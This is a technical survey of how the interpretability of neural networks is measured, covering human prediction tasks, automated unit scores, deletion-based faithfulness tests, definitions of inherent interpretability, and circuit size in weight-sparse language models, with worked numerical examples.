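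Moderate activations might have different causes from extreme ones, which would make the reference images misleading. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations form a single peak with smoothly thinning tails, not separate clusters. A smooth curve could still mix several causes, but then the 80% figure wouldn't show that people know what a unit usually does. For example, if a unit responds strongly to airplanes and moderately to fences, someone could know about the airplanes but not the fences.

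### Correct answers by elimination

A participant can also succeed without knowing what the unit responds to. If all nine weakly activating images show food and one query image shows a sandwich, she can choose the other one.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should then have been about 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored higher, 83% to 80%. Relative to these new baselines, ViT-B/32 scored higher, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

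The reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 could improve on its baseline by at most 40 points, and ViT-B/32 by 46.4. Dividing each model's gain by its maximum possible gain gives 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The control experiment shows that a three-point gap in the original scores means little, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

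### Replacing people with a formula

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a calculation called the Machine Interpretability Score, or MIS. It uses DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. For a query image q and a set E of nine reference images,

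s(q, E) = average similarity between q and the images in E

Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the query images with strong and weak activations, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the corresponding sets of reference images. The next step is to calculate how much more each query image resembles the strong set than the weak set:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The trial is easy if Δ⁺ is much larger than Δ⁻. A standard S-shaped function converts the difference into the probability of a correct answer:

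p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)))

If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are equal, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The constant α sets how quickly p rises with the difference between them. Zimmermann and colleagues chose it to match the range of human scores, using only 5% of the units that people had tested. They report a value of 0.16, presumably as a divisor, since multiplying the difference by 0.16 could never give a p above 0.66. In the formula, α would then be about 6. The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit.

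In the airplane trial, suppose the query image with the airplane has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong set and 0.20 to the weak set, so Δ⁺ is 0.40. The other query image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35, so Δ⁻ is −0.10. Then Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is 0.50, and p is about 0.95.

The formula can also reward elimination. Suppose the strong set is such a jumble that both query images are equally similar to it. The two terms containing E⁺ then cancel, leaving

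Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

This is positive whenever the weak query image looks more like the weak set than the strong query image does. The MIS can then be above 0.5 even though the strong set contains no clue about what the unit responds to.

### How well the formula matches people

Across the models in the human experiment, the average MIS and the average human score had a correlation of 0.98. Across individual units, the correlation was 0.80. Each unit's human score comes from only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the resulting noise would limit even an excellent measure to a correlation of about 0.82.

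The unit-level result is more impressive than the model-level one. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with two older similarity measures, the model-level correlations stayed at 0.98 and 0.99, but the unit-level correlations dropped to 0.50 and 0.70. A measure that works poorly for individual units can evidently still rank a handful of models well.

They also tested whether the MIS could predict new human results. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units from each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and showed them to 236 people. People found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring units harder. This is good evidence that the MIS predicts how people do on this task. It can't show that the task measures understanding, because people may also get answers right by elimination.

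### Scores for 835 models

The MIS made it possible to score more than 70 million units from 835 vision models. Doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, which fits its reputation among researchers as an unusually interpretable network.

More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about -0.5, although other experiments give conflicting results on whether accuracy or scale matters. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, which would make sense if extra units reduce the need for one unit to respond to several things. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that widening a given network would raise its score.

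Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 and scored it after each of 100 passes through the training images. The untrained network already scored above 0.5, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose.

One suggested explanation is that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, a high average score can mean only that a network detects simple things. A unit that responds to blue is easy to predict, but it may explain very little about how a network tells dog breeds apart.

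### What an average over units leaves out

Two very different networks can have the same average. Suppose every unit in network A scores 0.85, while in network B 70% of the units score 1.0 and 30% score 0.5. Both average 0.85, but people can't predict that 30% of B's units at all. Real models differ in a similar way. The best units score about 0.95 in almost all 835 models, so most of the differences between averages come from the worst units. Some models have a separate cluster of units that score only slightly above 0.5.

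The average also gives every unit the same weight. B may be easier to understand than A if its unpredictable units barely affect its outputs, but if those units determine most of its outputs, the predictable 70% are of little use. Weighting each unit by how much ablating it reduces accuracy would help, though this would still give too little weight to units that can substitute for one another.

Predicting a model is harder than predicting its units mainly because knowing what every unit responds to doesn't tell people how the network combines them. Suppose two scene classifiers each have a snow unit and a tree unit, and the units have identical scores in both. One classifier outputs "ski resort" when both units are active, and the other does so when the snow unit is active and the tree unit isn't. Someone who knows only what each unit responds to can't predict either classifier's output.

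Single units may also be the wrong parts to test. A network can represent a concept as a simple pattern across many units, each of which looks confusing on its own. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that weighted combinations of units scored higher than single units on an automated interpretability measure, whether a sparse autoencoder or a simpler clustering method chose the combinations. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic improvement over the original units when they applied the MIS to sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of GoogLeNet.

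### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that avoid several of these problems. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, then selected the features that mattered most for classifying 559 photographs, so that features the networks barely use wouldn't affect the result. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image. They saw no weakly activating images, so they couldn't answer by elimination.

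In the "where" task, people saw a new photograph and clicked on the place where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on how active the feature is there compared with the rest of the picture. A click on a spot with average activity scores 50 out of 100, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. In the "what" task, people described the feature in their own words, and a language program measured how similar different people's descriptions were. People also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The results come from 13,400 responses by 377 people:

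| Model | "Where" score | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and ViT-S learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks. ViT-B did better on both measures than all four foundation models, which are about its size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest scores, so asking people whether they understand a model is no substitute for testing them.

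The two tasks ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.82), which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the choice of task. The comparison may still favor ViT-B and ViT-S, because all the photographs came from ImageNet and the features were chosen for their importance in ImageNet classification. Foundation models learn from much more varied pictures. The scores also depend on how well each sparse autoencoder captured its network.

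Models had higher "where" scores when their features were active in small, well-defined areas (correlation 0.91). The scoring rule is unlikely to have produced this result, because it tends to give such features lower scores. When a feature is active in only a small area, most of the picture has below-average activity, so a random click will usually score below 50.

Scores barely correlated (0.14) with how much a network's heat maps overlapped with the regions people look at. The watermark objection would lead one to expect this. But with only six models, a moderate relation could easily have gone undetected.

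### Clarity and polysemanticity

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that scores units without a prediction task. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, crops them to the relevant parts and passes them through a large vision model such as CLIP. The vision model turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, and images with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

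A unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its images. Suppose a unit has three images, two of airplanes and one of a dog. The airplanes have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the dog. The clarity is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5.

Low clarity could mean that the images are cluttered or that the unit responds to several different things. Polysemanticity measures the second possibility. A clustering program splits the images into two groups and adds up the vectors in each, and then

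polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity between the two sums

In the example, the groups are the airplanes and the dog. Their sums have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so the polysemanticity is 0.69. A unit that responded only to airplanes would score much closer to 0. SemanticLens also measures redundancy, which is the average similarity between each unit and the unit most like it.

In user studies with more than 218 people, these measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. Dreyer and colleagues then scored the second-to-last layer of several well-known networks. ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers, and a ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer units than the standard version. The ResNet-50 result seems to conflict with the decline in the MIS during training, but the MIS was an average over nearly all layers. Later layers may become more specialised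 while the network as a whole becomes harder to predict.

Dreyer and colleagues also changed how networks were trained. Penalizing activations, which makes fewer units active at once, made units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Drop-out, which switches off random units during training, made the units of a VGG-13 network clearer but more redundant. The average clarity of the units would show only the improvement and miss the increase in redundancy.

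The comparison between ResNets and vision transformers is less reliable than the results of these training experiments. The usual cropping method didn't work on transformers, so Dreyer and colleagues used a rougher one. Background left in the crops could make the images for a transformer's units look less alike, which would lower its clarity even if its units were as specific as a ResNet's.

Clarity also doesn't guarantee that people can predict a unit. If all of a unit's strongest images show dogs on grass, its clarity will be high, but nobody can tell from those images whether the unit responds to dogs, to grass or to the combination. The "where" task can include photographs that would help to settle this, such as one of a dog on a beach, but clarity uses only the images that activate the unit most strongly.

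## Faithfulness to the model's computation

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output. For the watermark classifier, a heat map centred on the corner of the picture is faithful and one centred on the ship's hull is not, although both describe the same classifier. Faithfulness therefore seems to be a property of explanations, and it is unclear how one model could have more of it than another.

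One answer is to give each model the score of its most faithful explanation, among explanations up to a fixed limit of complexity k:

model's score at k = highest faithfulness of any explanation with complexity at most k

One method gives a model a high score if its best short explanation captures most of what it does. The explanation's complexity could be the number of highlighted words, or the number of sentences in a description. Another method tests only the model's native explanations, by checking whether they correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal variables. The first method applies to every network, but nobody can search through every possible explanation. Native explanations are easier to test, but most networks lack them.

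Both answers work only if faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically strict and call for a graded one.

### Deleting words

The usual measures for text come from the ERASER benchmark. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class for the input x, and let r be the words that an explanation highlights. DeYoung and colleagues define

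comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words and is 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Here the highlighted words account for most of the model's confidence and are almost enough on their own to produce it.

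Comprehensiveness and sufficiency detect different mistakes. If a review contains "dull" twice and the explanation highlights only the first, the model may be nearly as confident with that one removed, so comprehensiveness is low even if sufficiency is good. An explanation that highlights the entire review has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but doesn't show which words mattered. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the size of the explanation. They either take as many words as annotators highlighted on average, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

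They used the averaged version to compare several explanations of one film-review classifier. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention was less faithful than LIME by this measure, but it matched people's highlights better, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280.

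### Why deletion scores can't rank models directly

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that two models can get different deletion scores even when both explanations are perfect. Their example uses two models with four inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

A = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

B = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When every input is 1, both models output 1.0 and each input contributes exactly its coefficient, so the faithful attribution is known. A deletion test removes the inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, and averages the total drop in output after each step. The drops for A are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The drops for B are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. B scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

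The way a model combines its inputs also affects the deletion score. Model C outputs 0.7 if either x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if either x₃ or x₄ is present. Model D is the same except that it needs both inputs of each pair. The best deletion order gets a score of 0.60 for C and 0.925 for D. Deleting x₁ immediately lowers D's output by 0.7, but it doesn't change C's output until x₂ is deleted too.

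Trained language models vary just as widely. On one set of short Yelp reviews, the highest comprehensiveness any order could reach averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without accounting for this difference in the highest possible score.

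Their remedy is to rescale each score between the limits for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order in which the words can be deleted, and a 12-word review has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, a beam search approximates the limits by building orders one word at a time and keeping only the most promising. The experiments covered twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods. On a set of news articles, the rankings of models before and after rescaling had a correlation of only 0.25, while the rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.90. On long film reviews, the correlations were 0.93 for models and 0.99 for methods, so rescaling doesn't always change the rankings much.

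After rescaling, the best possible order of words scores exactly 1 for every model, so all models tie on the best-explanation score if an explanation is just an order of words. Models still differ in how close existing methods come to the best order. On long Yelp reviews, the best method reached 0.75 on a BERT classifier and 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier, and every other method also did better on BERT. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa classifier violates assumptions common to these methods, such as that words contribute independently. If so, a method without those assumptions might close the gap.

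The best explanation also depends on what kind one wants. One can say that in model C, x₁ and x₂ contribute 0.35 each, or that either of them is enough for the full 0.7. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) shows that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its inputs. Two common families of methods implicitly target different ones, and sometimes neither gives a complete explanation.

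### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting words can also create text unlike the model's training data. Removing "slow", "badly" and "acted" from the earlier example leaves "The film is and but the music is lovely". If the classifier becomes less confident, the explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness, whether the cause is the loss of those three words or the garbled sentence.

Replacing words with a mask, a placeholder for a missing word, doesn't solve the problem by itself. Models such as RoBERTa learn to fill in masks during their initial training, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the words hidden. A deletion test may hide all of them, and the model may have lost some of its ability to handle masks while training on its final task. The resulting errors may differ between models. *Robust Infidelity* (2023), which examines how much masking scores vary between comparable classifiers,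 cites earlier evidence that models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can have very different scores. In its own tests, the predicted class often stayed the same throughout the masking, even when the most important words were masked first.

One solution is to train a new network on texts with the important words already masked. This takes a lot of compute, and the score then describes the new network rather than the one in use. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) instead prepare the original network for masks while it learns its task. They leave half of the training examples in each batch intact and mask a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in each example in the other half.

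Across 16 data sets, training with masks didn't reduce accuracy on intact text, although the larger of the two models sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial tasks. When every word is masked, a model should be about as accurate as always guessing the most common class. Normally trained models were less accurate than that, while models trained with masks matched it. A statistical test also compared the networks' activations on masked test inputs with their activations on held-out examples, and only the models trained with masks consistently passed. The researchers acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the masked inputs are familiar to the model, only that the test found no evidence that they are unfamiliar.

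Researchers can measure faithfulness by masking the words a method ranks as most important, step by step, and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from random masking. On sentences from film reviews, a method that masks each word in turn scored 16.6, against 12.2 for plain gradients. When the masking method distinguished words that support a prediction from words that count against it, its score rose to 51.6. One gradient-based method scored −3.7, which means its choice of words was worse than random.

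The researchers couldn't test how much their training improved faithfulness, because a normally trained model's scores would be invalid. They also distinguish a model whose explanations are easy to check from one that is easy to explain, and training with masks guarantees only the first. Anyone using this technique to compare two models would have to retrain both, and the results would apply to the retrained versions rather than the originals.

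### Predicting the effects of interventions

Deletion tests reward explanations for finding things that matter. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, extend this idea to concepts inside a language model. They treat a concept as a direction v in the model's list of activations h, and remove it with

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) × v

Removing the concept direction v = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). A concept counts as more faithful if removing it changes the output more. But this measures the concept's importance, so an accurate description of a concept that hardly affects the output would get a low score.

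A stricter test asks whether the explanation predicts the size of the change. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build their definitions on this idea. They work at the company Guide Labs, which trained the language model Steerling-8B to meet these definitions. They measure changes in the logit ℓ, the score a model gives an output before converting its scores into probabilities. On their definition, a model is inherently interpretable with respect to a type of attribution and a set of interventions if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

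1. Nativeness: the variables in the attribution are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δℓ is the observed change and Δ̂ℓ the predicted one, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a chosen tolerance.
3. Validity: the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce. If the intervention is masking a word, the model must have trained on masked text.
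4. Interpretation: each variable has a description that people can understand and that accurately says what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen fraction ζ of the prediction, and the attribution reports whatever is left over.

"Agreement" here means that predicted changes match observed changes, not that the attribution matches human highlights. The Guide Labs team calls an attribution faithful if it meets the agreement and validity conditions. The other three conditions ensure that the attribution describes the real computation in terms people understand, without leaving out too much.

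A small invented model shows how the conditions work. It scores photographs for "ski resort" with

ℓ = 2 × snow + 3 × chairlift + remainder

For one photograph, the snow variable is 0.9, the chairlift variable is 0.4 and the remainder is 0.2, so ℓ = 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 3.2. Nativeness holds because the model computes its output from these variables. According to the attribution, setting the chairlift variable to 0 should lower the logit by 1.2. Running the model with this change gives a logit of 2.0, a drop of exactly 1.2, so agreement holds even with a tolerance of 0. Validity holds because many training photographs contain no chairlift, but it would fail if the intervention set the variable to 40. The two concepts contribute 3.0 of the 3.2, so coverage is about 94%.

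Someone has to compare the variable with the pictures to check whether the interpretation condition holds, because this cannot be calculated from these numbers. If the snow variable also responds to white sand, its name is misleading, but the model still passes the other four conditions.

The choice of interventions matters as much as the tolerance. If someone paints the chairlift out of the photograph instead of editing the chairlift variable, the snow variable might also fall from 0.9 to 0.7, perhaps because the network uses chairlifts as evidence of snow. The logit then falls by 1.6 instead of 1.2, and the model no longer meets a tolerance of 0. The perfect result for edited variables covers only the last step of the computation, and the network that detects snow may be as hard to understand as any other. Guide Labs accept this and say that their definition guarantees specific attributions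 but doesn't make every neuron understandable.

Attributions to input words need a similar check. Guide Labs define a word's contribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces it. By definition, this is right about masking that one word, so masking several words at once is a better test. In model C, deleting x₁ alone or x₂ alone changes nothing, so each gets a contribution of 0. Adding these up predicts that deleting both will also change nothing, but the output falls by 0.7. Model C therefore fails for pairs of inputs unless the tolerance is at least 0.7, while A and B both pass with a tolerance of 0. Unlike the raw deletion score, this test gives A and B the same result, as it should, because both attributions are perfect.

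As stated, a model either passes or fails the definition. To rank models, one could report the smallest tolerance each model meets and the largest fraction its concepts cover. The tolerances would need rescaling first, since doubling all of a model's logits doubles its prediction errors without changing which output scores highest.

Guide Labs argue that explanations fitted after training aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions. A gradient, for example, describes the effect of a tiny change to a word's numerical representation, while the reader usually wants to know the effect of removing the word. Guide Labs concede that such explanations can succeed in particular cases. Researchers can therefore run the agreement test on an ordinary network, even if nothing in its training makes success likely.

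### Two alternative definitions

An earlier attempt to build explanations into a network came from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. In its simplest form, their model is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each h measures how strongly a concept is present, and each θ is that concept's weight. In an ordinary linear model the weights are fixed, but here a neural network computes them for each input. The definition requires understandable concepts, a small k, and weights that change little between similar inputs.

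Without the last requirement, the model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network, because it could keep every concept h at 1 and compute the whole answer in the θ network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a training penalty that makes the model behave almost like a linear one around each input. On handwritten digits, the strongest penalty they tried reduced accuracy only from 99.11% to 98.7%.

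"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" tests faithfulness by setting one concept's weight to zero and comparing the fall in the predicted probability with the importance the model had given that concept. This avoids feeding the model unfamiliar inputs, but good results follow largely from the design, since zeroing a weight removes one term from the sum. If the concept were missing from the picture itself, the θ network, which sets the weights, might also choose different weights for the other concepts, and the test keeps those fixed. The Guide Labs definition improves on this test by requiring researchers to state which interventions they mean.

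Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a "testable criterion for inherent explainability" that applies to the whole model. They represent a model as a graph of connected calculations. Someone then annotates each part of the graph with a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim. For example, the claim might be that a part produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50, and the evidence might be a derivation from the formula. The annotations have structural coverage if they include every calculation, and compositional coverage if they also explain how the parts combine. Knowing what the snow and tree units respond to in the two scene classifiers from the previous section would give only structural coverage.

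Merry and colleagues applied the criterion to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. The researchers wrote one annotation for each predictor, four for groups such as demographics and treatments, and one for the whole model.

Meeting the criterion shows that a model is explainable, but Merry and colleagues don't claim that models failing it can't be explained. They do argue that dense networks, where every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer, have no workable division into parts. Even a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, which form about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets. This number is weak evidence for their claim, because nobody has to check every subset to find a good division, just as training finds good weights among far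 more possibilities than anyone could list.

The share of a network that annotations cover could serve as a graded score. Merry and colleagues advise caution, because it is hard to know in advance which part of the network matters most. The score would also depend on how much work people had put into annotating each model, so a low score might only reflect a lack of effort.

### The full list of weights

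Faithfulness alone can't measure how interpretable a network is, because every network would get the highest possible score. The complete list of a network's weights and operations is a perfectly faithful explanation of its computation, and anyone with this list and enough time can predict the effect of any intervention exactly. But nobody understands a large network by reading its millions of weights.

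The Guide Labs definition rules out the list of weights because most weights have no accurate description that people can understand. But this doesn't fully answer the objection. Merry and colleagues consider a linear regression with 10,000 inputs. If each input has a clear name, the regression meets all five of the Guide Labs conditions, since it computes its output from named inputs, predicts every change exactly and leaves nothing out. Yet knowing that 10,000 contributions add up to a prediction gives most people little idea of why the model made it. Merry and colleagues call such an explanation vacuous unless someone can sort the inputs into meaningful groups. The 2018 definition handles this case better because it requires k to be small.

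A better reply is to score faithfulness at a fixed complexity. Take models A and B again, and add an invented model E = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The explanation may name only the k largest contributions, and its score is the share of the output that they account for:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model E | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

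At k = 4 the explanation is the full list of coefficients, and all three models tie, as the objection predicts. At smaller limits their scores differ. B counts as more interpretable than A here because it relies on fewer inputs, which is a fair reason as long as the limit is explicit. But B beats E at k = 1 and loses to it at k = 2, so a ranking at a single limit can be misleading. Reporting scores at several limits would show where the order changes.

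Researchers must also decide how to measure complexity. Counting coefficients works for these models but not for a network whose weights have no individual meaning. With circuit pruning, researchers instead count the units or connections a network needs for a task. Any such count is a rough guide to difficulty, because readers differ in what they can treat as a single step, as Lalor and Guo point out.

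A limit on complexity still allows some explanations that are short and faithful but uninformative. Suppose someone explains the ski-resort model with a single variable called "resemblance to a ski resort", which is equal to the logit. The model computes this variable, its name is accurate, and editing it changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. To exclude this explanation, the interventions must include changes to the photograph, because the single variable doesn't predict how the logit changes when someone paints out the chairlift. The attribution to snow and chairlifts predicts a drop of 1.2, which is reasonably close to the actual drop of 1.6.

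## The size of the circuit that performs a task

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is enough to perform a given task. Researchers can set a level of performance and measure the size of the circuit needed to reach it, instead of limiting an explanation's complexity and measuring its faithfulness. A network is more interpretable by this measure if its circuits are smaller. If 12 parts of a network are enough to close a quotation, someone can study those 12 and ignore the rest, but a circuit with 100,000 parts may be no easier to understand than the whole network.

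### Counting coefficients and nodes

Researchers have long used size to compare simpler models. For a linear model, they count the nonzero coefficients, since an input with a coefficient of zero has no effect. Lasso regression keeps this number low by penalizing large coefficients during training, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Billa et al. treated any coefficient below 10⁻⁶ as zero and found that lasso models had fewer terms than ordinary linear regressions. Adding squares and products of the inputs made the models much longer, since even ten inputs have 55 squares and pairwise products.

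The usual measure of a decision tree's size is its number of nodes, which are the branching points and end points. Billa et al. compared ordinary trees with those from GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees were almost as accurate and much smaller, but took up to 100 times as long to train.

Lipton points out that a tree's total size can also grow much faster than the path to a prediction. A balanced tree with ten levels of branching has 2,047 nodes, but each prediction passes only ten branching points. A person can easily follow one prediction through this tree but could not take in the whole tree at once.

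Comparing sizes across model families is harder still. A balanced tree with 15 nodes makes a prediction with three yes-or-no checks, while a linear model with 15 coefficients uses 15 multiplications. The counts also depend on which family suits the task. A linear model needs two coefficients and a cut-off for the rule "x₁ + x₂ is above 1", but a tree can only approximate it, using many checks. For the rule "x₁ and x₂ are both above 0.5", a tree needs two checks, and no linear model can reproduce it exactly.

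*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) proposes three counts that apply to any family of models: how many inputs affect the output, how many pairs of inputs interact, and how many inputs sometimes raise the output and sometimes lower it. Two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. These counts describe only how the output depends on the inputs, so two networks with identical outputs get identical scores even if one computes those outputs in a much more complicated way.

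### Measuring circuits in a language model

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) developed a count of what happens inside a network. They trained small language models on Python code to predict the next token, which is a word, a symbol or a fragment of text.

The models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each entry is called a channel. Attention heads copy information between positions, and layers of neurons called MLPs process the information at each position. Both read from the channels and write their results back.

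Some of the models were dense, with no limit on how many weights could be nonzero. Others were weight-sparse, meaning that the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few nonzero weights, each neuron connects to only a few channels, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many of them.

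Gao and colleagues measured a model's circuits as follows:

1. Choose the tasks. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string (a piece of quoted text) with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" comes next.
2. Define the parts. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.
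3. Learn a mask. Each node gets an adjustable number that switches it on or off. Training changes these numbers, but not the model's weights, to reduce the errors on the task plus a penalty for every node left on.
4. Mean-ablate everything outside the circuit. Each node that is off outputs its average activation over the training data, whatever the text. If a neuron averages 0.3 and rises to 2.0 after an opening quotation mark, freezing it at 0.3 removes the information that there was one.
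5. Find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. The loss for one prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a steady p of 0.86 gives a loss of 0.15.
6. Count the edges and take the geometric mean over the tasks. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the ordinary mean is 370, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 10 × 100 × 1,000, which is 100. One huge circuit therefore has less influence on the result.

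The mask training has many settings, and poorly chosen ones leave unnecessary nodes in the circuit. The researchers tuned the settings separately for every model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

### Smaller circuits in sparse models

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were about equally good at predicting Python code. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

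The circuits were sufficient, because the model still performed the tasks with everything else mean-ablated. To test whether they were also necessary, the researchers ablated only the circuits. Performance dropped sharply, so the rest of the network could not easily make up for the missing nodes.

Counting edges somewhat favors sparse models. If ten neurons each read from the same ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model with one in ten weights nonzero has about 10. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) avoided this by counting nodes in models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a period or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

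Sparsity also makes models less capable. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer to be nonzero, circuits shrank but predictions of Python code got worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, probably because a wider model has more possible places for its connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Keeping circuits understandable also proved difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. This measure therefore supports training small sparse models for study rather than as replacements for large models.

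### How the model closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the Python code for this task, the string follows an opening parenthesis, and the parenthesis and quotation mark form a single token. The circuit then works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer process this token. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
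2. At the end of the string, an attention head takes a weighted average of the quote type over the earlier positions. The quote detector sets the weights, so the opening mark counts far more than anything else.
3. A positive average raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative average raises the probability of a single one.

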